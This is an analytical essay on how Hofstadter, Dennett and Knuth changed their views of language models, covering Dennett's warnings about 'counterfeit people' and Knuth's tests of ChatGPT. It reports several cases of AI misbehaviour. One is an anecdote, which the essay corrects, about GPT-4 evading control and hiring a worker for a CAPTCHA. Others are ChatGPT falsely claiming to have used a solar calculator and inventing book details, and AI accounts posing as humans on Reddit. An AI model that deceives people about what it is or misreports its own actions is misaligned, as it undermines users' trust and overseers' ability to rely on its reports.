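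Hofstadter already knew about most of the things on this list before 2023. In June 2022 he had acknowledged that networks played Go better than the best human and wrote fluent prose on a huge range of topics, but he still found GPT-3 hollow. The important change over the next year was therefore that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave sensible answers to the kind of question GPT-3 had answered badly. He told Brooks that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could".

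The earlier barriers are weak evidence about machine intelligence in general, because separate programs with narrow abilities overcame them. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. These barriers are better evidence about how reliable Hofstadter's forecasts are. Someone who has been wrong about chess and then about translation has reason to distrust his next confident prediction about what machines won't do soon. The later barriers are stronger evidence about machine intelligence, since by 2023 the same chatbot could translate, answer questions and write verse, and nobody had designed it specifically for any of these tasks.

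The models' knowledge and speed also frightened him. He said that GPT-4 might take one second to do something that took him an hour, and that such systems had a million or a billion times his knowledge and were a billion times faster. These figures are loose, since an hour is only 3,600 times as long as a second, but even that is a large difference if the quality is comparable. In 2023 it often was not. Hofstadter said the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he thought they might be far more intelligent "very soon."

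### A network without loops

Kim passed on an audience question about how language models had changed Hofstadter's view of human thought. Hofstadter answered that they reinforced his belief that creativity comes from the brain's hardware and nothing else. But he was "completely surprised" that the models are feed-forward networks, because he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. It made no sense to him, and he took this to show that he was naive.

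Hofstadter had written about GPT-3, also a feed-forward network, a year earlier without alarm. Now, however, such a network was doing things he counted as thinking. He had also been concentrating on other work. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, an email interview published no later than June 2026, he told Horgan that most of his activity over the past thirty years had been seeking and creating beauty.

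Readers of the podcast transcript soon replied that a language model does have a loop, because the software feeds each new token back in as input. A model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in a row to choose one token, however hard the question is. But if it writes an answer of 500 tokens, each run can build on the results of earlier ones, and the longest possible chain is 50,000 steps. A model working out 17 × 24 can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then read both results on a later run and add them to get 408, much as a person does sums on paper. It might have got the answer wrong if it had to give it at once. Developers have since trained models to write out long working before they answer, and these models rely on the loop much more than GPT-4 did.

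The loop is narrow. If the model chooses among 65,536 possible tokens, each choice carries at most 16 bits of information. The software normally also keeps the numbers that each layer computed for earlier tokens, which can amount to gigabytes, and the model uses them for every new token. So others were right to object that one commenter went too far in comparing the model to someone who, with every word, forgets everything they were thinking and remembers only what they said. But the model never revises the stored numbers, and whatever the top layer has worked out can get back to the bottom layer only through the chosen token. In the brain, signals constantly run backward as well as forward between regions.

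So Hofstadter was right about a single run of the network but wrong about the whole process of writing an answer. The correction removes some of the mystery, since the system as a whole can take as many steps as its text allows. But this feedback doesn't amount to a strange loop, since a thermostat also has feedback and has no self. The nearest thing to a strange loop in a chatbot's output may be a sentence that points out an error earlier in the same answer and corrects it, because that sentence is partly about the process producing it and also affects what the process does next.

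In September 2026, Aaronson took the point about self-reference further. That year's models can discuss themselves, Gödel's theorem and self-reference better than most people can, and they learned to do so from the same training that lets them discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares this to ordinary computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input. Nobody had to add this ability to the design, because any machine that is general enough has it. Self-reference did play a famous part in mathematical logic and computer science, but mostly in proofs that something can't be done, such as Gödel's. Aaronson thinks the old idea that has held up is that intelligence is largely prediction, and that good prediction amounts to compressing data well.

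He rejects the idea that a machine needs explicit self-reference before it can converse intelligently, but would honor it as one of history's most important wrong ideas, alongside geocentrism and phlogiston. He and many other readers took this idea from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, though he admits that Hofstadter never wrote that engineers would have to build in self-referential loops. Alexis Hunt, the first commenter on the post, agreed with much of it but argued that the self-reference that matters for intelligence is introspection, the ability to reason about one's own thinking. Hunt noted that it is hard to tell whether models have this ability, because they can so easily make up an account of what they were doing, and that people may do the same.

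His surprise led Hofstadter to suggest to Kim that the human mind was perhaps less mysterious and less impenetrably complex than he had imagined when he was writing his books. This doesn't quite follow, because even if a machine can do a task by a simple method, people may do it by a complicated one. Hofstadter had made the same distinction after Deep Blue, when he concluded that its success showed something about chess rather than about the human mind. Calling a language model simple is also misleading. An engineer can describe its architecture in a few pages, but training produces billions of weights that are so complex that nobody can fully explain what they do.

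### What he was afraid of

"It's quite terrifying," Hofstadter said of how fast all this was happening, one of many such remarks he made on the podcast. He said he thought about it almost constantly and was depressed in a way he had not been for a very long time. Brooks found him no calmer two weeks later. He was jittery "almost every moment of every day" and felt lucky when reading, drawing or talking with friends distracted him.

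Hofstadter mostly feared that machines would eclipse humanity. He thought people would become a very small phenomenon next to something far more intelligent, which they would understand no better than cockroaches understand people. We would have "handed the baton over to our successors". He could accept this if it took hundreds of years, but he thought it was happening within a few. He was therefore upset partly by the pace, though he did not say why a slow replacement would be so much better than a fast one. Perhaps it would give people time to adapt, or to influence what their successors were like.

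Hofstadter knew he was vague about dates. When people asked what he meant by "soon", part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part said he had no idea. Even so, this was an enormous change for someone who had thought in terms of hundreds of years.

He said even less about extinction. It was not clear to him whether the systems would destroy us, but he thought it "certainly conceivable". He gave no probability, and people can use "conceivable" for a chance of one in a million or one in three. Many people have since quoted the interview as a warning about extinction, which is partly fair, but he mentioned extinction only briefly before returning to the prospect of humans being eclipsed.

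Hofstadter did not explain in either conversation how machines would come to do harm. He did not argue that they would pursue aims nobody intended, that their makers would lose control of them, or that people would use them as weapons. He argued that their superior intelligence would make humans insignificant. His comparison with cockroaches doesn't explain the harm either, because people have never managed to get rid of cockroaches. When Kim asked him what else in history had terrified so many smart people, he immediately answered "Fire". She asked what we could learn from that, and he said he didn't know, then suggested caution. He added that we might already have set the forest on fire and that he saw no way back.

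Being eclipsed by machines is not obviously a harm in the usual sense, because it would happen even if the machines were kind and everyone lived comfortably. It is terrible for someone who thinks that human dignity depends on the depth of the human mind, as Hofstadter did when he first heard EMI's mazurka, and less terrible for someone who doesn't rank people by intelligence. Hofstadter even said that machines might eclipse us "rightly so", because people forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time, but many forgetful people don't conclude that they deserve to be replaced.

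Hofstadter drastically revised his capability claim and, at least in these conversations, his understanding claim too. He stated his risk claim briefly and gave no argument for it. His fear may still be reasonable, but he did not explain how likely a catastrophe is or how one would happen.

### Three essays against chatbots

Hofstadter also published three essays in the *Atlantic* that summer, and he sounds very different in them from how he sounds on the podcast. The earliest, *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* (2023), came out on 22 June, a week before the podcast. Indiana University's technology office had sent its staff and students an email with the subject line "Experiment with AI", and he was horrified to realize that "experiment" was a command. He called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society". But he also wrote that they constantly produced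 bizarre word salads, and that friends had sent him two ChatGPT "proofs" of Fermat's last theorem with middle-school-level errors. As far as he could tell, he wrote, the systems had not understood anything they had ingested "in the way that an intelligent human being would".

The second essay appeared on 8 July. A reader had asked GPT-4 to explain why Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the model had answered in the first person, as Hofstadter. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the answer "a travesty from top to bottom".

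Hofstadter compared GPT-4's account of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with the real story, which was partly accidental. As a graduate student in physics, he found a book on logic by Howard DeLong in a university bookstore, and it revived his teenage interest in Gödel. Later, while writing a dialogue for his manuscript, he typed "FUGUE" at the top on a whim. The dialogue wasn't a fugue, but the word gave him the idea of writing dialogues that did have the structure of Bach's music. A model that continues text plausibly is unlikely to produce this account, because the plausible reason for writing such a book is a lifelong fascination with deep connections. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him as writing that GPT-4's version had "zero authenticity", and that he found such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

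In this essay, he described a threat to truth. He argued that systems with no experience of anything outside text make confident statements, and that intelligent people take them for reliable authorities. If enough people make this mistake often enough, it will, in his view, undermine the shared idea of truth on which all human society depends. This argument describes how harm would happen, which his remarks on extinction did not. It also requires the machines to be unreliable, whereas his fear of being eclipsed requires them to become very good.

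In *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, also from July, Hofstadter expresses both attitudes. He begins by saying that the scariest thing about AI is the singularity, a runaway explosion of intelligence that would leave humanity far behind. The rest is about translation apps. He describes struggling through three minutes of Chinese for a club of AI enthusiasts in Hangzhou, and writing to a dead friend's family in Italian, which took two or three times as long as English would have. He expects people to stop learning languages once a phone can speak for them in their own voice. He ends by calling the machines fast but without any "inner life of their own".

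Much of this is consistent with the podcast. Machines can be unreliable now and still overtake people within a few years, and Hofstadter mentioned their blunders to Kim as well. His complaint about authenticity doesn't depend on how clever GPT-4 is, since a brilliant forger who wrote a memoir in his name would also have produced a fake. Even the line about understanding in the June essay is compatible with machines understanding in some other way, or to a lesser degree.

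The remark about inner life is harder to square with what he told Kim. If today's systems have ideas, and therefore think, and are therefore conscious to some degree, then they have at least a little inner life. One could suppose that he changed his mind between one statement and the next, but the order is wrong for that. He denied that chatbots understood like people on 22 June, the podcast granting them some consciousness appeared on the 29th, on 8 July he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", and on the 13th Brooks quoted him as saying that we would soon have to grant such machines "some degree of aliveness". (He must have recorded the podcast after the beginning of May, since he mentions Hinton's regrets.)

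It seems more likely that he had not made up his mind. His own theory inclined him to grant that the systems think when he considered what they could do, but he found no sign of a mind behind what they wrote, particularly in his name. He called the models threatening or frightening in every one of these pieces, so his fear was constant even though his view of whether they understood anything varied. The podcast alone is therefore not proof that Hofstadter now believes language models think, and a fair account of his view would also cite the essays.

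Aaronson says Hofstadter is "way too smart to deny what's happened" or to invent reasons why it doesn't count. He links to Hofstadter's essay about foreign languages as an example of his gloom, though in that essay Hofstadter says the machines have no inner life. Aaronson's praise fairly describes Hofstadter's view of what AI can do, but on whether anything in the machine understands, it fits the podcast much better than the essay.

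### What he has said since

Hofstadter's old school in Geneva asked him for words of wisdom for its students, and he sent back a satire that was too long for the intended poster. In *Lucky You! Musings from an Oldster for Today's Younger Generation* (September 2024), he congratulates the young on never having to learn a language, draw a picture, find their way across a city or write their own love letters. He tells them to confide in AI friends, which he calls more trustworthy than human ones, and ends with a cry of "Singularity ho!" He also makes fun of himself. His June 2023 essay opened with him giving up a stick-shift car, and the satire describes "AI killjoys" as the children of people who complained about automatic transmissions.

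He still expected, or pretended to expect, that people like him would soon seem as remote as Neanderthals. But in the satire, people do nearly all the damage to themselves by handing over things they used to enjoy doing. He had already worried about this with translation apps, and a convenient phone could cause such damage without any superintelligence.

Hofstadter's most direct later statement on machine minds is a letter that Marcus published, with Hofstadter's permission, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* no later than November 2025. A reader had written to Hofstadter about signs of consciousness in language models. He replied that he had received dozens of such emails in the past year or two, most of them full of excited talk about recursion and equations such as "Alignment × Love = Awakening". He said the passages sounded to him like regurgitated science fiction about conscious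 robots, thousands of examples of which the models had absorbed, and that nothing in them resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking".

Hofstadter blamed the Eliza effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's words. It is named after a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, about suffering, joy, curiosity, humor and the fear of death. He also sent the reader a piece based on his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, which shows what he would accept as evidence of real thinking in a machine.

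Marcus introduced the letter as compassionate but skeptical, and it sounds closer to Marcus's views than to what Hofstadter said on the podcast. In 2023 Hofstadter thought it was enough for a system's symbols to track the world consistently. In the letter he says a self needs a life in the physical world, which no chatbot has, however well its words track things. With that requirement, accepting that a system's words have meaning leads much less easily to accepting that it is conscious. He doesn't mention his earlier argument, so he may have abandoned it, or he may not have been thinking about it while answering a stranger's email.

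The texts he was judging were also a poor sample. If someone talks to a chatbot about its awakening for long enough, the most plausible continuation is for the chatbot to talk about its awakening too, just as a solemn answer had once been the plausible reply to a solemn question about fried eggs. These conversations show little about how the same model would handle a difficult proof or an original analogy. Hofstadter admitted that he had become jaded about such emails. Far better models than GPT-4 were available when he wrote the letter, so greater ability alone had evidently not made him readier to see a mind in them. He did not say whether he was still afraid.

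## Daniel Dennett: alarm about machines that pass as people

Dennett and Hofstadter were old friends who had co-edited *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology about the self, and both believed that minds arise from parts that have no minds. ChatGPT gave Dennett no reason to revise that belief. He became alarmed in 2023 because almost anyone could now make a machine that passes as a person, and the danger he saw in this doesn't depend on whether the machine thinks.

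### Tools, not colleagues

Dennett always accepted that a machine could in principle be conscious. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains a debate between Dennett and the New York University philosopher David Chalmers. There, Dennett called people "robots made of robots made of robots" and said that someone could in principle make them out of other materials. But he was sure that nobody would. He compared it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which we won't do because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He added that the world already has plenty of conscious agents.

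He also thought the engineering was a very long way off. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) wrote that turning Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, into a believable agent would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson. He had been just as doubtful in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes a passage in which Dennett says the task is far larger and harder "than the cheerleaders have claimed". According to The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, he doubted it because computers lacked the autonomy and the social practices from which human comprehension grew.

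Dennett's slogan was that we should make tools, not colleagues. A colleague can take responsibility for a decision, and he thought no machine was close to that. He once challenged the students in a seminar at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty is that a promise is only credible if the person making it has something to lose. Prison is barely an inconvenience to a program, and dismantling the robot doesn't kill it if a copy of the software survives. (He made the same point about people. If everyone had a weekly backup, jumping off a bridge would be a weekend amusement.)

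In those years he worried that people would trust such tools too much. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea of machines overtaking and ruling us to an urban legend, and complained that it distracted from a nearer danger, "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step toward this would make sense at the time. If a program diagnoses disease better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. After enough such steps, nobody would remember how to do the work without the machine.

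Chalmers doubted that people would stop at building tools. In the debate he pointed out that Tesla's cars at first only showed the driver a route, but the company later added a button that let the car follow it. He argued that armies and banks would have much stronger incentives to remove human control. Dennett granted that this was a real issue and answered mainly that we shouldn't want machines with that much autonomy. Chalmers was the better forecaster here, since companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But Dennett was giving advice as much as making a forecast, and the advice may still have been good even though the industry didn't take it.

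Dennett had also been attacking humanlike software for years. He admired Alan Turing but regretted that the Turing test rewarded deception, since a machine passes by convincing a judge that it is human. He called the friendly voices and canned jokes of programs like Siri "false advertising". In the 2017 book, as Maden quotes it, he already wanted people jailed for creating or using an AI "that impersonates a human being". In the 2019 essay, he also warned about forged recordings, which he thought might end the brief period when photographs counted as evidence.

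### The argument of May 2023

Most of Dennett's case was therefore in print before ChatGPT existed, and by then he had also encountered a model that imitated him. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that part of his unease came from this project, DigiDan, by the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel. They and a colleague took GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, and trained it further on Dennett's writings. They then asked both the model and Dennett ten philosophical questions and had people try to pick his answer from a set of five. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time, about what they would score if they recognized his answer two times in five and guessed otherwise. Ordinary participants did little better than chance.

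In "The Problem With Counterfeit People," published in the *Atlantic* in May 2023, Dennett wrote that societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust they depend on. He wrote that AI now allows anybody to make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many digital settings.

When something talks sensibly to us, we treat it as a person, and Dennett thought even experts found this almost impossible to resist. In Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025), a report on a symposium held in Dennett's honor, the neuroscientist Anil Seth notes that hardly anyone thinks AlphaFold is conscious, which supports Dennett's view. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and much of its machinery resembles a chatbot's, but it doesn't talk.

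Dennett also argued that fakes would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned reliable ways to expose them. He didn't spell out the arithmetic, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 callers to a bank are fakes, and that the bank has a test that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real people. The test will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine customers. About five in six of the flagged callers are real, and five fakes still get through. Most of the burden of even a good detector therefore falls on honest people, and it lasts as long as the fakes keep coming.

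Dennett also wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He warned that whoever controls the counterfeit people can use them to hold our attention, play on our fears, and persuade us to accept policies that make us easier to manipulate. Or we may stop paying attention to anything, which would help the manipulators nearly as much.

Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others, just as it is a crime to knowingly spend a forged banknote. According to Daily Nous, he proposed a watermark modeled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and refuse to copy. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that recognizes the watermark and interrupts the fake with a warning. AI companies would be liable for any misuse of their products and of anything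 those products made. Anyone who disabled a watermark would face "horrific penalties".

### What changed and what didn't

Dennett first feared that people would overrate machines they knew they were using, and later that they wouldn't know they were using a machine at all. In both cases the harm comes from a human mistake, so a reader who thinks GPT-4 understands nothing can accept every step of the essay.

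In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett conceded that he, like many people in the field, had largely failed to anticipate large language models. But he didn't announce that consciousness or superintelligence was near. He had gone from recommending better habits and laws to spending almost all his energy on the danger of machines that pass as people, and he described a recent talk in Santa Fe as an attempt to "scare the bejesus" out of the audience. "I'm an alarmist," he told Tufts Now, "but I think there's every cause for alarm." This isn't a reversal in the sense that Hofstadter's was, because Dennett had no record of saying that fakes were harmless. He had already warned about them and became more alarmed as he saw the danger emerging.

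### Feral software

Dennett's 2019 essay relied on a phrase from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought such machines were "helpless by themselves". His 2023 *Atlantic* essay no longer relied on this idea. It says that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, and that evolution is "not restricted to living organisms".

Dennett explained the idea to Tufts Now by comparing software to animals. Darwin saw that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs have evolved to live around people, but people don't control their breeding. Feral pigs, which can be extremely destructive, descend from animals that people once bred. Dennett thought software was now escaping human control of its reproduction too, since programs copy very accurately and change very fast, and copying with variation leads to evolution.

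Evolution also needs selection, meaning that some variants get copied more than others, and human attention can supply it. If people share the fakes that amuse or enrage them and ignore the rest, the fakes that survive will be good at amusing and enraging people, though nobody intended it and no program has aims. That much is plausible, and it explains why Dennett wanted to punish people for passing fakes along.

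He went further and said that recent experiments had "basically shown" that software could replicate without human help. The evidence he gave for this was too weak. He told Tufts Now the story of the CAPTCHA and the hired worker, but in his version GPT-4 apparently works out that its makers are testing it, evades their control and goes out on the web. Researchers had actually given the model the task. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 says that the model was ineffective at copying itself and avoiding shutdown in early tests. His statement that feral software had arrived "today, not next week" was therefore premature if he meant programs that spread on their own, though more defensible if he meant fakes that people spread.

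### What he said about Hofstadter

Around the end of 2023, Dennett discussed Hofstadter on the podcast Theories of Everything, and then the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend. According to excerpts that circulated online, Dennett was "very distressed" about AI and sided with Hofstadter. He compared claiming to have solved alignment to claiming to have a simple solution to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He didn't believe people who promised control systems that would prevent bad behavior, because, he said, nobody has ever written a program of that size without bugs.

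This gives a reason for expecting machines to get out of control, which Hofstadter had not offered in his own interviews. But Dennett probably did not share Hofstadter's most painful fear, that the mind would turn out to be a bag of tricks. Dennett had been saying for decades that it is one, so a machine that did the same tricks would not have humiliated him. He told Tufts Now that consciousness is real but works "like card tricks", with evolution as the conjurer, and he thought this made it more wonderful.

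Dennett died in April 2024. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he said "Yawn!" to the idea of a strong artificial general intelligence that becomes conscious and enslaves us. This was odd, since he had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Perhaps he thought that machines could do terrible damage without being conscious or wanting to rule anyone, which fits what he said about bugs and feral pigs. He then told the interviewer, over Zoom, that a fake Dennett on the screen was a practical possibility. Without new rules, he said, we would lose the capacity for trust, and that "could be the end of civilisation".

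### Can Dennett call anyone counterfeit?

Philosophers quickly noticed that Dennett's warning about counterfeit people seemed to conflict with his famous "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them sensibly. Someone playing against a chess program does this when they expect it to defend its queen. On Dennett's account, a thing has beliefs to the extent that this method works on it, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real. A reader of Daily Nous imagined someone who knows this theory answering that it is useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real. Another complained that Dennett now needed to give a criterion for telling counterfeit people from real ones.

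The best reply is that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, finds the distinction in an article Dennett wrote in 1971. Every person is an intentional system, but some intentional systems are not persons, because being a person is a moral or legal status. Schliesser, a philosopher and former student of Dennett's, had commented on a draft of the *Atlantic* essay. Dennett's challenge about the contract supplies a reasonable candidate for the missing criterion, which is that a person is someone who can make a promise and suffer for breaking it.

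Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* raises a related question about how Dennett can warn of machines that nobody can distinguish from people, given that he rejected the idea of philosophical zombies. These are imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but have no consciousness. Dennett thought the idea was confused, because if no possible test could separate a zombie from a human, there would be no difference between them.

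But a chatbot only has to pass as a person for the length of a conversation, whereas a zombie is supposed to pass every test forever. A forged banknote may fool a shopkeeper and still fail under a microscope. The objection will become harder to answer if machines acquire long memories, stable characters and something to lose, and Dennett himself had said that some of our best friends in the future could be robots. His proposed ban could still be justified then, because a machine that openly says it is a machine isn't counterfeiting anything, while one that says it is human is lying about what it is, whether or not it also deserves to count as a person.

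### An old crime and strong words

Commenters on Schliesser's post thought the essay described ordinary fraud. One wrote that swindlers were already courting lonely people on dating apps, and that those who fell for human swindlers would now fall for machines. Another pointed out that a counterfeit person who arranges a date will not turn up. Schliesser himself noted that politicians still vote in person, and that banks and governments have long been in an arms race with identity thieves.

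AI makes romance fraud cheaper, because a program can run thousands of conversations for very little money, whereas a human swindler has to sleep and can keep up only so many romances at once. Seeing a face on a call no longer proves who someone is. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance worker had paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call in which the other participants, who appeared to be senior colleagues, were all deepfakes. Meeting in person still works, as the commenter said, but it is slow and expensive, which is why so many people had stopped doing it.

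Schliesser also doubts the comparison with money. In his view, forgery mainly hurt the ruler, who needed control of the coinage to collect taxes and pay debts, and forged coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Governments stopped executing forgers in the nineteenth century without any collapse of trust. This weakens Dennett's historical case for harsh penalties more than it weakens his argument about trust, because counterfeit people can do harm even when everyone accepts them as real. For example, a fake witness who is believed may send someone to prison, whereas a forged coin that everyone accepts still works as money.

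The essay's language is harder to defend. Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", which ranks them above nuclear weapons. His only argument for the ranking was that they reproduce, and in 2023 they needed a great deal of human help to do so. He also hedged his deadline in the *Atlantic* essay by saying that it might already be too late, so it is hard to say what observation would have counted against it. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024) takes its title from the phrase and continues its author's long-running argument against the demand for severe punishment. Schliesser found alarmism out of character for Dennett, whom he knew as a sunny man. He worried that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance society, which would also damage trust. He also thought Dennett had idealized democracy,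 since no large society has ever run on the informed consent of its citizens. Parties, newspapers and interest groups make up for some of what voters don't know.

Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Dennett may also have been worried because fakes threaten the advantages that highly educated people have in an economy that rewards handling information. That may be right, and the article's author admits to similar fears. Such a motive could explain why a professor might notice the danger early, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is. Dennett said he would be grateful to anyone who could show that he was wrong.

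### Do people mistake models for humans?

Machines can now pass as people, at least in short exchanges of text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of Turing's test in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

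Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. A paragraph of text that anyone could write was therefore enough to make it a convincing fake. This fits Dennett's view that regulation should target the people who make and use the fakes.

Those judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine. People without that warning should be easier to fool, and an experiment that became public in April 2025 suggests that they are. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, some of them under invented identities, such as a trauma counselor. The researchers said that no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Some readers may have wondered and said nothing, and it is easier to pass as a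 person in a comment than in a friendship. The forum's moderators and many of its users were furious when they found out.

Speakers at the 2025 symposium were gloomy about this. Felipe De Brigard, who studied with Dennett and now works on memory and imagination at Duke University, said that people's ability to detect deception develops far more slowly than AI's ability to deceive. He thought we had already lost the battle. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. The experiments show that fakes can pass as real, as Dennett's argument requires, but they don't show that trust in general is collapsing. People may simply believe less of what strangers tell them online, and for some of them that would probably be an improvement.

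### Disclosure rules

Several governments have adopted part of what Dennett asked for. California acted before his essay appeared, and since 2019 has banned the use of undisclosed bots to sell something or sway a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to tell users that they are artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires chatbots to identify themselves from August 2026 unless it is obvious what they are. It also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic media. Since September 2025, China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and forbidden people to remove them, which is close to Dennett's rule about watermarks.

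None of these laws bans counterfeit people outright, and the penalties are not horrific. A user who sues under California's companion law can claim $1,000 per violation. The European fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The EURion pattern works because a forger needs a copier or a scanner, and only a few companies make them. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave out the watermark without anyone's cooperation, and a phone that looks for watermarks will then give no warning. In 2019 Dennett had considered the opposite approach, certifying what is real. He imagined courts going back to photographic film, kept in tamper-proof systems until a jury saw it, and then asked how long it would take somebody to cast doubt on those systems too.

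## Donald Knuth: a revised opinion without alarm

Donald Knuth, an emeritus professor at Stanford, has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming* since 1962 and insists on checking every correction to it himself. In February 2026, when he was 88, a language model solved a mathematical problem he had been working on for several weeks. He was delighted, and announced that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

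### What Knuth had said about AI

Knuth was never a prominent critic of AI. In his 1974 Turing Award lecture, he granted that the field was making significant progress, but saw "a huge gap" between what computers could do in the foreseeable future and what ordinary people can do. This was a doubt about timing that nearly everyone in computing could have shared. Another remark, quoted in Nils Nilsson's 2009 history of AI, was generous to the programs of the time. Knuth found it intriguing that they could do essentially everything that requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking.

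In 2023 ChatGPT described Knuth's views more strongly, writing that he had expressed "some skepticism" about whether AI could reach human-level intelligence and creativity. It gave no source, and in the same session it apparently made up a letter by Winston Churchill, so its description is poor evidence of what Knuth thought.

### Twenty questions

ChatGPT wrote this in reply to a test that Knuth had devised. He was corresponding with Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the software Mathematica, who had been showing him what the chatbot could do. As Knuth (2023) tells it, he thought of twenty questions while biking home, and a graduate student put them to ChatGPT for him on 7 April. He wrote them all before seeing any answers. Most of them tested unrelated skills, and he cared more about the form of the answers than about the facts. He asked for a sonnet that is also a haiku, for example,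 and whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday. (ChatGPT gave a long warning about the difficulty of predicting markets and missed the fact that they close on Saturdays.)

One of Knuth's questions for ChatGPT was where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan. His father had asked the chatbot Eliza the same thing in 1968, just before a trip there, and Eliza had replied, "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT answered Kagoshima, at noon, and gave coordinates. Knuth didn't remember enough physics to check this, but a correspondent told him it was wrong. The sun is never directly overhead north of about 23.5 degrees latitude, and Kagoshima is at 31.5 degrees north.

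Knuth next asked, "Why did you say that?" ChatGPT replied that it had used a solar calculator. He was testing whether it could work out what "you" and "that" meant, and he wrote that it passed "with flying colors". But the explanation was almost certainly false, because the free chatbot had no such tool.

He also asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for the binomial coefficient C(−1, −1). C(*n*, *k*) normally counts the ways to choose *k* things out of *n*, so negative numbers need a convention. Knuth's convention makes the value 0 whenever *k* is a negative integer, but Mathematica returned 1. One reason to prefer 0 is Pascal's rule, C(*n*, *k*) = C(*n* − 1, *k*) + C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1). With *n* = *k* = 0, the rule gives 1 = 1 + C(−1, −1), so C(−1, −1) has to be 0. ChatGPT wrongly said that Mathematica returns 0, and also said that 0 is incorrect because the value is undefined. Knuth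 said ChatGPT had "fouled up beautifully", in marvelous English prose.

Knuth at first thought the answer about *The Haj*, a novel by Leon Uris, was the best yet. ChatGPT gave the book 51 chapters and an epilogue, in three titled parts of 18, 17 and 16 chapters. These numbers add up to 51, but the real book has 77 chapters, no epilogue and different part titles. Knuth thought that hardly anyone who didn't know the book could have doubted the answer, because its confident tone lent credibility to "made-up nonsense".

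He nevertheless called the answers as a whole extremely impressive, "sometimes astonishingly so", and rated the wordsmithing above 99% of what people write. When he asked for a sentence made only of five-letter words, ChatGPT got five of the eight words right, which he thought was better than most people can do. He complained that the knowledge behind the prose was often shallow or fake.

The student had used the free version of ChatGPT and told Knuth about a paper reporting that GPT-4 did better. In early May, Wolfram gave GPT-4 a programming question that Knuth had sent him, about converting text such as "2b" into the base-16 number it represents. GPT-4 answered with one line of code. Knuth called this the best possible answer, assuming Wolfram wasn't tricking him, and was amazed that GPT-4 had recognized which programming language he meant.

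None of this made him want to work on AI. He ended his letter to Wolfram by saying that he would leave such research to others and spend his own time on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy". He added that the topic was too important to ignore completely, but "emphatically not for me".

### Three routes through a cube

Almost three years later, Knuth was writing about routes through networks for a future volume of his book. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the problem that had held him up, which concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points. Each point has three coordinates, *i*, *j* and *k*, which run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with *m* − 1 wrapping around to 0.

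A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. The problem is to find a method that, for every *m* greater than 2, splits the arrows into three such routes, using each arrow exactly once.

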